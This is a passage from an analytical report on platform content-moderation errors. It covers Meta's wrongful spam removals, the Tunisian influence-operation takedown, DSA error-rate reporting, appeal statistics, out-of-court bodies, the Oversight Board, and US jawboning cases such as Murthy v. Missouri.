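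### Genuine news and protest slogans as spam

On March 17, 2020, as schools in many places were closing because of the coronavirus, Facebook users were unable to post links to news about the closures. They received the notice "This post goes against our community standards on spam" (The Japan Times, 2020). Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, blamed a bug in an automated system that removes links to abusive websites. PBS's *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020) adds that he denied any connection with changes to the moderation workforce, and that Facebook restored the posts later that day.

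That outcome is about as good as a removal error can have, since the company admitted the mistake and reversed it within hours. But a notice that a school will close at noon is useless if it is restored that evening. Removing posts as spam also implies that people acted dishonestly, when they only passed on the news.

Spam rules were also prominent in the cases that Human Rights Watch collected after October 7, 2023. The organisation called in English, Arabic and Hebrew for evidence of online censorship of any view on Israel and Palestine, and had received 1,285 reports by November 28. Its researchers checked screenshots, notices and the context of each post, and excluded cases with too little evidence or with content that could amount to incitement. Of the remaining 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

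Meta most often gave spam as its reason in these cases. Instagram and Facebook removed comments such as "Free Palestine" and "Ceasefire Now" as spam in hundreds of cases, and in dozens of them also stopped the user from interacting with other posts. A filter that looks for the same short phrase in thousands of comments will catch protest slogans as well as spam. Human Rights Watch could not inspect the software, so it is not certain that repetition triggered the removals. Instagram also stopped some users from sharing the organisation's call for evidence, which it treated as spam.

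The sample cannot show how often Meta made such mistakes. People chose to send in their cases, nobody counted the posts that Meta left alone, and those who answer a call from Human Rights Watch are not typical of all users. For the same reasons, the ratio of 1,049 to one is weak evidence of whether supporters of Israel had fewer posts removed. The call reached people in Israel, but many may not have wanted to help the organisation. The researchers said that the distribution of their cases need not match that of censorship overall.

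Human Rights Watch called the censorship "systemic and global". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta censors pro-Palestinian views on a global scale, report claims* (2023) records that Meta admitted making mistakes but denied systematically suppressing one side. Meta objected that about a thousand examples from so much content could not prove systematic suppression. It is right about that, but it has the figures that could settle the question, and Human Rights Watch notes that it does not publish the error rates of its automated tools.

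Some of the findings don't depend on a representative sample. In more than 300 cases, users gave evidence that they were unable to appeal, often because the appeal button did not work. Others described penalties that escalated from removed comments to lost features to a warning that Meta might disable the account. Many then posted less, or wrote in code to get past the filters. The filters therefore changed the record available to anyone who later studies what people were saying in those weeks.

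The removals also affected urgent news. Instagram took down a repost from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Arabi in which Gaza's health ministry said that Israeli forces had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate before bombing it. Human Rights Watch presumes the software removed the post because of the ministry, which belongs to a government led by Hamas. Journalists also lost their accounts. Instagram suspended Leila Warah, a correspondent in the West Bank, restored her account after her publication reported the suspension, and soon suspended her again. Meta said it had locked some prominent accounts after signs that someone had broken into them, so not every lost account was a moderation error.

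### Penalties that outlast the mistake

BSR was better placed than Human Rights Watch to explain why Meta made moderation errors in May 2021, because BSR could interview Meta's employees and examine internal data. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content and missed more violations in Hebrew. Some Israelis also lost posts and access to features by mistake. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis.

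On the busiest days, Meta had up to ten times the usual number of cases and too few reviewers who spoke either language. Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect, and their mistakes probably carried over into the software trained on their decisions.

A wrongful removal often came with a strike, and strikes reduced how many people saw the user's later posts. Meta cancelled the strike if the user appealed and won, but left it in place if the user never appealed. An activist who was too busy to contest a deleted post in the first week of fighting could therefore reach fewer people in the second week, when the post no longer mattered.

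An employee of a Meta contractor carelessly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags while copying terms from an American Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Instagram users then could not find posts under the name of one of the holiest mosques in Islam, days after Israeli police had entered it during prayers. Users reported the block on May 11, and Meta explained it the next day.

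WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, correctly shut down groups belonging to designated terrorist organisations, but in doing so mistakenly disabled the accounts of some journalists and academics, who may well have joined the groups to report on or study them. It later reinstated those accounts.

BSR found no deliberate bias, but concluded that Meta's conduct appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression and their ability to share what was happening as it happened. BSR could not determine how many removals would have been right, because nobody had data on how much content in each country broke the rules. The finding on Arabic and Hebrew also doesn't account for any difference in how often speakers of each language broke the rules.

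In its final update, Meta (2025) reports that it has fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. That count is generous, because Meta treats a recommendation as complete once it has met its own commitment, even if it committed to only part of the recommendation. One of the 16 is a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect. Meta launched it in November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis that prompted it and a year after the next one began. Meta has shelved another recommendation, to tell users more precisely why they received a strike, in favour of higher priorities.

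### The Tunisian takedown

On May 29 and 30, 2020, Facebook disabled the accounts of journalists, bloggers, musicians and restaurant managers in Tunisia. *Transparency required*, published that June by the digital rights organisation Access Now, reported that local groups had listed more than 60 such accounts. Facebook told the owners that the decision was final and did not explain it. Some of the bloggers had already been censored under the regime that fell in 2011.

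Meshkal's *Facebook Deactivates Accounts of Bloggers, Journalists, Artists* covers the following week. On June 4, a Facebook spokesperson said that a "technical error" had removed a small number of profiles and that the company had restored them. On June 5, Facebook announced that it had dismantled an influence operation run from Tunisia. Facebook's *May 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) lists 446 pages, 182 Facebook accounts, 96 groups, 60 events and 209 Instagram accounts in a network that Facebook tied to UReputation, a public relations firm whose fake accounts posed as locals in other African countries.

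The operation was real, and Facebook seems to have taken down innocent accounts along with it. Andy Carvin, who led a parallel investigation at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, told Meshkal he was "almost certain it was an accident" because the innocent accounts went down at the same moment as the operation's but were not in the data Facebook had shared with him.

Haythem El Mekki, a radio journalist who lost his account, offered an explanation that Facebook did not. He said the company had counted as part of the firm anyone who was friends with an employee, or who had run a page or shared a group with one. He partly inferred this and partly relied on a source he would not name, so it remains unproven. If he is right, Facebook mistook acquaintance for membership, and its rule would catch many of the journalists, DJs and publicists in a capital city, since they are likely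 to know each other. Facebook's *October 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) confirms that the company's rule of removing everything connected to a foreign operation was still in force that year. How many people that rule covers depends on what counts as a connection.

The campaigners who tried to help made mistakes too. IWatch, a Tunisian watchdog with a direct channel to Facebook, submitted 56 requests to restore accounts, and Facebook restored 22 of them. After the announcement, IWatch checked its list and found that 13 of the people on it had worked for UReputation. None of the 13 got their accounts back. If each request concerned one account, Facebook also did not restore 21 accounts that IWatch had not linked to the firm.

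People with connections got their accounts back faster. A French journalist, Benoit Delmas, regained his within five to seven minutes of his magazine contacting Facebook's office in France. Hamdi Toukebri, a DJ, lost his personal account and a page with 14,000 followers that he used to advertise events, just as Tunisia was emerging from three months of pandemic restrictions. He had no one to contact, and his account and page were still offline when Meshkal published its report.

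Access Now spoke to people who had lost photographs of their children and of relatives who had died. Many said they were reluctant to open new accounts because they no longer trusted Facebook. A person who worked with the Tunisian government told Meshkal that the government was coordinating with Facebook at the time on information about Covid-19. Anyone who gave up on the platform would therefore also miss genuine health warnings, and counts of disabled accounts don't include that harm.

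Wrongful removals can also destroy evidence. In the same weeks, Syrian activists accused Facebook of disabling thousands of accounts and pages that had documented war crimes since 2011. Access Now suggests that the company was removing posts that named militias. Restoring an account can recover such material only if the platform has kept it. BSR later recommended that Meta find a way to store removed content that people might need to seek justice.

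### What an accusation does to the people near it

Facebook's June 5 announcement lost Toukebri his only advocate, although it named UReputation rather than him and he denied any link to the firm. He told Meshkal that IWatch had been helping him until then and stopped answering him afterwards. IWatch's president had written that the group was not proud to recover the accounts of people who had helped to deceive voters. The group's caution is understandable, because UReputation was accused of helping a candidate who had used his own media to attack IWatch.

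Experiments show a similar effect on public opinion. Chow and Levin (2025), in *Muddying the Waters*, surveyed 2,563 adults in the United States and 2,664 in Canada. All read about an imaginary protest in 2025 against an oil pipeline that ran too close to a community's water supply. Some then read that no foreign country had interfered. Others read that the intelligence services were 75 or 100 per cent certain that Russia, Norway or Saudi Arabia had given the protesters money or training.

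The accusation increased support for punishing the protesters. The share who strongly agreed that the government should arrest them rose by 6.8 percentage points in the United States and 8.4 in Canada. The share who strongly agreed that the government should meet their demands fell by 5.1 points in the United States and 3.7 in Canada. The effect did not differ significantly between protesters from an environmental group and those from a Black or Indigenous rights group. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's summary, the accused country didn't matter either, so alleged help from Norway was as damaging as alleged help from Russia.

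Chow and Levin's respondents had no reason to doubt the accusation, so the experiment measures the effect of an accusation people believe, not how much of the damage remains after a retraction. But a false accusation from an intelligence service would initially look the same to the public, and Chow and Levin point out that such claims are common. In 2019, for example, a Belgian minister said intelligence services had told her foreign powers were directing the climate protests. The services denied it shortly afterwards.

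Officials can also gain by dismissing a true story. Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, summarises a survey experiment on politicians facing a scandal. Those who falsely called the story fake news kept more of their voters' support than those who apologised or said nothing. This worked across parties, but less well when there was video of the wrongdoing. A dam operator who has ignored an inspection report is similarly tempted to blame outsiders, and a resident who posts only a written account is easier to dismiss than one who filmed the crack.

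### When action comes too late

The Tunisian case is also a reason not to wait too long. Carvin's laboratory, DFRLab (2020), called the network Operation Carthage and found that it had targeted people in ten African countries. About 3.8 million accounts followed at least one of its pages. The network had supported Faure Gnassingbé's re-election as president of Togo in February 2020, and it stayed up until that spring, more than three months after the vote. DFRLab had been investigating for nine months by then, so it had started before the election.

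No one has shown that the pages changed the result. Gnassingbé had been president since 2005 and had many other ways to win. The demonstrable harm is that Togolese voters read supposedly independent local pages during an election without knowing that a foreign firm ran them. Facebook could restore El Mekki's account, but it could not undo that harm after the election. The takedown did come in time for Côte d'Ivoire, where the network was backing a former president and the vote was four months away.

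Acting late can do harm with genuine accounts too. For two months after the American election of November 2020, Donald Trump and his allies told their followers that it had been stolen. Twitter banned him on January 8, 2021, two days after his supporters attacked the Capitol. In the following week, mentions of election fraud across several platforms fell by 73 per cent, from 2.5 million to 688,000, according to Zignal Labs' figures in The Washington Post's *Misinformation went down after Twitter banned Trump*. The attack itself and Congress's confirmation of the result probably caused some of the fall, but a drop of that size suggests that a few prominent accounts had been sustaining the claim, and that suspending them earlier would have reduced it sooner.

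BSR's review records a similar failure in May 2021. People BSR interviewed said that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp to organise attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis and on journalists, and some posts inciting violence stayed up on Meta's other platforms. The harm from those attacks cannot be reversed on appeal.

These cases justify acting early against whatever is demonstrably deceptive or dangerous, but not against everyone involved. In Togo, Facebook could in principle have closed the pages that posed as local news as soon as it established that they did not belong to locals. It could have waited until after the election to work out which Tunisian DJs knew which publicists, because the deception depended on the pages and not on their administrators' personal profiles.

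## Counting and correcting the errors

Facebook admitted in 2020 that it had disabled innocent Tunisian accounts, but said only that the number was small. Platforms now publish much more about their mistakes, largely because European law requires it. But nearly all the figures concern single posts, and would not include someone whose account was removed in a network takedown.

### The European reports

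Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database and to publish regular summary reports. The reports differed so much that outsiders could hardly compare them, so the European Commission introduced a common template, first used in reports covering the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked the reports of eight platforms against 630 million database records.

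The template asks each platform how well its automated moderation performs. These are the answers from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

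Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is the least useful column because it includes decisions to leave harmless posts alone. For every 100 Facebook posts that break the rules, the software finds 52, misses 48 and wrongly flags about two harmless ones. Its accuracy rounds to 100 per cent because harmless posts vastly outnumber the rest.

Some of the other figures probably don't fit the template's definitions. TikTok's recall of 93.8 per cent should be the share of violations that its software finds. But Social Media Today reports the same figure as the share of violating content that the software dealt with without human review, so TikTok may have entered the wrong quantity. YouTube's recall for users' posts, 0.15 per cent, is stranger. YouTube reported about 30 million actions against posts on its own initiative. If software took all of those actions and found only 0.15 per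 cent of violations, users would have posted some 17 billion violating items in six months.

Precision matters most to people whom a platform has wrongly moderated, and although the precision figures look good, they still imply many errors. According to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026), TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them with no person involved. At the previous half-year's precision, about 2.3 million of those automated removals would have been wrong.

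The law also requires platforms to break these indicators down by official EU language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, and X covered seven. TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Neither Arabic nor Hebrew is an official EU language, so even a fully compliant report would not have revealed the uneven error rates that BSR found for May 2021.

The database should let outsiders check the summaries, but the two often disagree. TikTok reported 259 million actions on its own initiative in its summary and 169 million in the database. X reported 21 million in its summary and none in the database, where nearly all its records concern synthetic media. Records also arrive late, with a median delay of about 18 days for TikTok and 31 for X, so a researcher could not use them to see what a platform was removing as a flood developed.

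### Meta's estimate of its own mistakes

In January 2025, when Meta loosened its moderation rules, it estimated that one or two of every ten items it had removed the month before might have been mistakes. It had been removing millions of items a day, and at that rate every million removals would include 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes.

Meta then said it had roughly halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the first quarter of 2025, but did not explain how it calculated this, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta reported that the reduction had passed 75 per cent.

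A platform can make fewer mistakes without judging posts any better. If it removes half as many posts with the same error rate, it makes half as many mistakes. Engadget reports that Meta's spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in the quarter when its mistakes halved. The spam figures are not specific to the United States, so they aren't conclusive, but they show that much of the improvement could have come from removing fewer posts.

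Meta published a better measure in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put worldwide precision above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram, or roughly one wrong removal in ten. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 gives around 91 and 92 per cent. These figures are at the better end of the January 2025 estimate, which was too rough to show whether precision has improved much since.

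Meta emphasises that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. The error rate among removals can still be much higher, because removals are only a fraction of posts. Meta counts posts in the hundreds of billions per quarter, and 0.1 per cent of 200 billion is 200 million.

The method behind the precision figures is sound. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), reviewers label a sample of the items the company acted on, sometimes with two reviewers per item and a third to break ties. Because Meta draws the sample itself, the result doesn't depend on who complains. Reviewers can still share a misunderstanding or miss a convincing fake. The measure leaves out a minority of enforcement actions, and it counts pieces of content, so it gives little information about wrongly banned accounts.

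A half-yearly average also hides a bad weekend. Suppose precision is 91 per cent on every day but two, when it falls to 50 per cent. If the number of removals is the same each day, the half-year average drops only to about 90.5 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a real example, in which a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025. Meta did not say how long the period was, which countries it affected or what people lost.

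### Fake accounts and influence operations

The published figures for fake accounts are very large and don't include error rates. In a report under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, Meta said it had acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. TikTok removed 147.7 million in the fourth quarter, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Most were probably mass-produced accounts that no real person would miss. But if Facebook was wrong about only one in 10,000, it acted against about 180,000 real people's accounts in those six months.

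No large platform appears to publish a false positive figure for its takedowns of influence operations. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) is among the most detailed publications on these takedowns. For one network run from Israel, it lists 215 Facebook accounts, four pages, 1,044 Instagram accounts, their follower counts and about $100 of advertising. It does not state how many accounts Meta restored or how many owners appealed. Google's bulletins and X's announcement of August 2026 also count only what the companies closed.

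Meta has reasons to expect few errors in these cases. Investigators look at each network, and the takedowns are small compared with the billion fake accounts. But Meta also uses automated detection to remove accounts connected to networks it took down earlier, and the Tunisian case shows how badly a rule based on connections can go wrong.

That case allows a rough estimate of the error rate. Facebook listed 182 Facebook accounts in the network and restored 22 after requests from IWatch. If each request concerned one personal account, and Facebook's list already excluded the restored ones, at least 22 of 204 accounts, or 11 per cent, were false positives. One takedown that went badly can't establish the average rate, but any platform could do the same calculation for every takedown and publish the results.

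In December 2025, Meta relaxed its rules for genuine communities caught up in an operation, but it did not say how many such communities it had removed under the old rules.

### Why appeal results don't give the error rate

The appeals data that platforms publish are sometimes used to estimate their error rates. An older version of X's *DSA Transparency Report* described its "possible rate of error" by the number of appeals and successful appeals. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calls the share of complaints that a platform reverses "the closest thing" to a self-graded error rate.

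Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts. Users appeal 10,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 4,000. The reversal rate is 40 per cent, but nobody has looked again at the other 90,000. If the platform was right about all of them, it made 4,000 mistakes, an error rate of 4 per cent. If they resemble the appealed ones, the rate is 40 per cent. In general,

error rate = a × r + (1 − a) × u

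where a is the share of removals that users appeal, r is the share of those that were wrong, and u is the share of unappealed removals that were wrong. The appeals give a and an estimate of r. They do not give u, which has the most weight.

| Unappealed removals that were wrong | Total mistakes | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 4% |
| 2% | 5,800 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 13,000 | 13% |
| 40% | 40,000 | 40% |
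| All | 94,000 | 94% |

Even the 4 per cent minimum assumes that the platform was right to reverse those 4,000 decisions. The second reviewer can reverse a correct decision or uphold a wrong one.

People who believe they did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, which suggests that u is lower than r. That assumption is weaker during a flood. A resident carrying furniture upstairs has no time to contest a deleted warning, and by the weekend the warning no longer matters to her. An operator with thirty accounts may open thirty more instead of appealing, or may routinely appeal every ban.

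A platform could estimate u with the same kind of random check that would measure a detector's precision. If reviewers checked a random sample of 400 of the 90,000 unappealed removals and found 40 mistakes, the estimate of u would be 10 per cent, give or take three points, and the overall error rate would be about 13 per cent.

Figures from the second half of 2025 show how far the two kinds of measurement can differ. In the table, the data on actions come from Trujillo and colleagues, and the data on complaints come from Maynard. The last two columns are calculated from their data.

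| Platform | Actions on own initiative | Complaints | Reversed | Reversals per 100 actions | Errors per 100 implied by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8m | 6.6m | 30.1% | 1.2 | 4 |
| Instagram | 55.9m | 8.7m | 39.9% | 6.2 | 3 |
| TikTok | 258.7m | 15.4m | 46.2% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| YouTube (posts and advertisements) | 78.2m | 7.0m | 9.6% | 0.9 | 3.7 to 13.7 |

On Facebook and YouTube, appeals uncovered only a fraction of the errors implied by the platforms' own precision figures. On Instagram, reversals alone were twice the implied errors, which is possible only because the two figures cover somewhat different decisions. Precision covers automated decisions, while people can also complain about human decisions, account penalties and posts that the platform refused to remove. Even so, the worldwide Instagram figure, at up to 13 errors in 100, is easier to reconcile with 6.2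 reversals than the European one is.

YouTube's low reversal rate may reflect better decisions, stricter reviewers or more frivolous complaints. The platform imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the same half-year, almost all of those Maynard found across the large platforms.

Appeals can show that an automated rule's error rate has changed even if nobody knows the true rate, as long as the same kinds of people keep appealing. X's older report describes engineers re-examining a rule when the rate of successful complaints rises or falls sharply. They can notice the change only after the appeals arrive.

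### Internal appeals

An internal appeal, made to the platform that took the decision, is by far the most common remedy. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, or about 50 million. Most people could not have obtained these corrections from anyone else.

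Software now handles many appeals. Unlike the repeated check in the Al-Shifa case, a second automated review is useful if it uses new evidence. For instance, a language model might read a post that a similarity score had flagged. EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) describes the Commission's preliminary view, reached in October 2025, that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge decisions effectively.

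Account bans are harder to contest than post deletions. Constantin describes Athenia Rodney, who had run a group called JuneteenthNY for 17 years when Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had seized the accounts. She sent identity documents, complained to an American regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. Meta also restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later for a different reason, and then restored it a second time, so a successful appeal does not necessarily change how the software classifies the account.

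### Europe's out-of-court bodies

The Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to independent bodies certified by national regulators, but few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

Platforms lose most of these disputes, but the reported rates need careful interpretation. Maynard finds that 85.5 per cent of decided disputes went against the platform, while the Commission's figure for the first half of 2025 is 52 per cent. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), covering April 2025 to March 2026, suggests why the rates differ so much. The centre, which handles disputes about Meta's platforms, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, made 10,285 decisions. In 7,378 of them, the platform never supplied the content, so the user won by default. Where the centre could see the content, it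 overturned 59 per cent of the platforms' decisions. Counting defaults as losses for the platform raises the rate to 88 per cent. Maynard's figure probably includes many defaults too.

Winning a default decision doesn't show whether the platform was wrong, because nobody has examined the case, and the decision doesn't bind the platform. The centre often doesn't learn whether a platform has carried out its decisions. In more than 1,000 cases from three civil society groups, it knew of only a handful of decisions that platforms had implemented.

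The rate also depends on the type of dispute:

- For removed posts, the centre overturned 52 per cent of the decisions it could review.
- For posts that a platform had left up despite a complaint, it overturned 63 per cent. Most of these concerned hate speech.
- For suspended accounts, it overturned 35 per cent, but it had seen the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases.

The second figure shows that platforms also err by doing too little. None of the three figures can be used to estimate how often platforms are wrong, because people who pursue a case this far are even less typical than those who file an internal appeal.

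The centre mostly agreed with the platforms on misinformation. It upheld all 12 removals it reviewed and 214 of 310 decisions to leave a post up. Twelve removals are too few to prove much. The centre also asks whether a platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account, which is a different question from whether the poster was sincere.

For a suspension, the centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Someone wrongly banned as part of an influence operation may have no such post to send, because a finding of coordination rests on logins, timing and links between accounts. The resident's clip of brown water would look harmless, and the evidence against her would be on the platform's servers.

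### The Oversight Board

The Oversight Board can order Meta to restore a post or account, and it can recommend changes to Meta's rules. It chooses a few cases that affect many people, so it is not a practical remedy for most individuals.

On June 4, 2026, Meta's Oversight Board issued its first decision on how Meta disables accounts. Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board Thinks Its Rules For Banning Accounts Are Baffling* that the Board had "due process concerns". These concerns matter greatly for network takedowns, where an account owner has to guess which connection or pattern led to the ban.

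On October 20, three days after the No Kings suspension, the Board's co-chairs issued a statement about elections. The Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It asked why the coalition's accounts were not in cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts human review before Meta acts against them. It also said Meta should have sent the restrictions on the Brazilian president's advertising accounts to expert reviewers.

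Cross-check might well have prevented both errors, but it covers only a list of important accounts, and the people who first report a flood are not on that list beforehand. Extending it to everyone would require human review of every ban, which is feasible only if the threshold for such severe measures is high enough to keep their number small.

After Brazil's 2022 election, the Board asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election work performs. Four years later, it found that Meta still cited figures such as the number of accounts removed, without public metrics that would reveal gaps in its enforcement. The number of removed accounts can rise because a detector has improved or because it has started flagging innocent people.

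On December 2 the Board announced another case about a disabled account. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), the account had a profile picture of Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders and a racial slur in its name, but no posts. Two users reported it, a person reviewed it, and Meta banned it in February. The owner never appealed, and Meta referred the case to the Board. The case may clarify when a profile alone justifies a ban, but it will not test a ban based on coordination, and it has little in common with the situation of most flood victims.

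### How long a correction takes

Crisis rumours have no standard lifespan, but the earlier cases give a rough idea of the timescale. On Telegram, half of all forwards came within about two hours of the original post. The riots in Southport began the day after the murders. In the invented example of the valley, everyone knows by morning that the dam has held.

| Route | Documented time | Example |
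|---|---|---|
| Contact with the company's staff | 5 to 7 minutes | A French journalist in Tunisia, once his magazine had called Facebook |
| The platform's own correction | About 90 minutes for the page to return, four hours for full access | No Kings |
| Internal appeal | A week, ending in refusal | The English teachers in Portugal |
| Out-of-court body | 65 days on average | Appeals Centre Europe |
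| Oversight Board | About ten months before the case opened | The Romanian profile |

Apart from the 65 days, these are single cases, and software can decide an internal appeal in seconds. Still, the two routes that worked while a rumour was still circulating involved people with unusual access or public attention. The formal routes, which are open to nearly everyone, are too slow for a suspended resident to warn her neighbours in time.

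The slow routes can still repair damage that lasts longer than the rumour, such as a strike or a deleted archive. In one case from the appeals centre, a Romanian user challenged a TikTok suspension in March 2025. The centre received the post in May and found that it did not break the hate speech rule. TikTok carried out the centre's decision to restore the post and remove the strike.

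## What courts have decided

Unlike most appeal bodies, courts can force a platform or a government to hand over evidence and can make decisions that bind it. But the person suing must first show that the court can hear the case, and many disputes about moderation end at that stage, before a judge considers whether the restriction was justified. In American federal courts this requirement is called standing. A plaintiff must have suffered an injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct and that a ruling in the plaintiff's favour is likely to remedy.

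The table lists the main cases and whether a court weighed the restriction itself against the reasons for it.

| Case | What the outcome turned on | Did a court weigh the restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Murthy v. Missouri (US, 2024) | Standing | No |
| O'Handley v. Weber (US, 2023) | Whether a state office coerced Twitter | No |
| Hines v. Stamos (US, 2026) | Standing | No |
| Moody v. NetChoice (US, 2024) | Whether lower courts had analysed two state laws fully | No |
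| Mekić v. X (Netherlands, 2024) | Duties to give reasons and explain automated decisions | No |
| Two Facebook cases (Germany, 2021) | Whether Facebook's terms were fair to users | Yes, by balancing the rights of both sides |
| Dutch outlets against the EU (2018) | The outlets withdrew | No |
| RT France v. Council (EU, 2022) | Whether a broadcasting ban was lawful | Yes |
| Anuradha Bhasin (India, 2020) | Whether an internet shutdown followed the law | It set the test and left the government to apply it |
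| Lula's campaign against Meta (Brazil, 2026) | Equal treatment of two candidates | No |

### Suing over government pressure

In 2022, Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the Biden administration, alleging that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election, a practice known as jawboning. The users were three doctors, a conservative pundit and Jill Hines, who campaigned in Louisiana against pandemic restrictions. In July 2023, Terry Doughty, a federal district judge in Louisiana, barred much of the government from contacting the platforms about such posts. The regional appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld a narrower order. Its opinion, *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), describes officials urging the platforms to remove content and the platforms "seemingly" complying.

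In June 2024, in Murthy v. Missouri, the Supreme Court reversed that order by six votes to three. It did not decide whether the officials had acted unlawfully. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, for two connected reasons:

- The plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts because of something the government did.
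- Their evidence about the past did not support that prediction, because it rarely linked a particular official to a particular platform's decision about a particular plaintiff.

*Plaintiffs Lack Standing to Sue Over Government Jawboning* (2024), a blog post by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes the majority's complaint that the lower courts had made no "specific causation findings". The platforms also had their own reasons to act. Facebook, for instance, announced stricter rules on Covid-19 in early February 2021, before White House officials began communicating with it. Of the plaintiffs, Hines came closest to establishing standing. The majority thought she could just about trace some past restrictions to the government, but could not show that more were coming.

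Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch (NYU Stern, *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory*). Alito thought Hines had shown enough to have standing, and he would have held that the White House had probably coerced Facebook. He warned that officials could now get away with coercion if it was subtle enough.

The majority's rule makes sense as a limit on vague complaints, but it is hard for a wrongly flagged user to satisfy. The notice she receives gives the platform's own reason, and she would not know if an official had sent the platform a list that included her account. Proof linking the official to the platform's decision is usually in government or platform files, and she may need a lawsuit to obtain it.

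### What followed Murthy

The case then went back to Judge Doughty, who in November 2024 let the plaintiffs request documents to try to prove standing. The new Trump administration took office two months later and agreed with the plaintiffs' account of events. The parties signed a settlement on March 23, 2026. Doughty accepted it two days later, ending the four-year case, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

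The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree* is much narrower than the settlement's publicity suggested. It binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. For ten years they may not threaten five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress the plaintiffs' lawful posts, or dictate the platforms' moderation decisions about those posts. No one else's posts are covered. The agencies may still give platforms information and call a post false, provided they attach no threat. If an agency breaks the decree, the plaintiffs must give it at least 15 business days to fix the breach. After that, the court can only declare the offending statement void and order the agency to withdraw it.

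The decree is also explicitly not an admission of anything. In *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, DiResta (2026) criticises Missouri's attorney general for announcing that the decree "acknowledges" censorship by the Biden administration, when it only repeats what the plaintiffs alleged. The Justice Department (2026) pointed out that the district court had found that officials had probably caused some plaintiffs to lose their accounts. But the Supreme Court had reversed the order that rested on the district court's findings and said many of them appeared to be clearly wrong.

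Other plaintiffs have not proved their case in court either. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. sued over the moderation of his posts about vaccines, and the Fifth Circuit found that he lacked standing too (Above the Law's *Fifth Circuit*). The government has since settled with Children's Health Defense, the group Kennedy founded. In May 2026 it also settled Berenson v. Biden, then pending before the federal appeals court in New York (Justice Department, 2026). None of these settlements includes a ruling on whether the government broke the law.

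### When the plaintiff can prove the flag

In O'Handley v. Weber, the user had proof that an official had reported his post. After the 2020 election, Rogan O'Handley, a conservative commentator, said on Twitter that fraud was rampant and called for an audit of every Californian ballot. A state office responsible for countering false election information reported the post through a portal that Twitter provided for officials. Twitter labelled the post as disputed and, after further posts, suspended his account.

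In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that he had standing to sue the state because the report had brought his post to Twitter's attention. It then ruled against him on the merits, because the office had not threatened Twitter, which remained free to ignore the report, and because the government may tell a private company what it thinks of a post. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

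Officials may not go further and coerce. In NRA v. Vullo, decided a month before Murthy, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a New York regulator would have violated the First Amendment if, as alleged, she had threatened insurers to make them stop doing business with the NRA.

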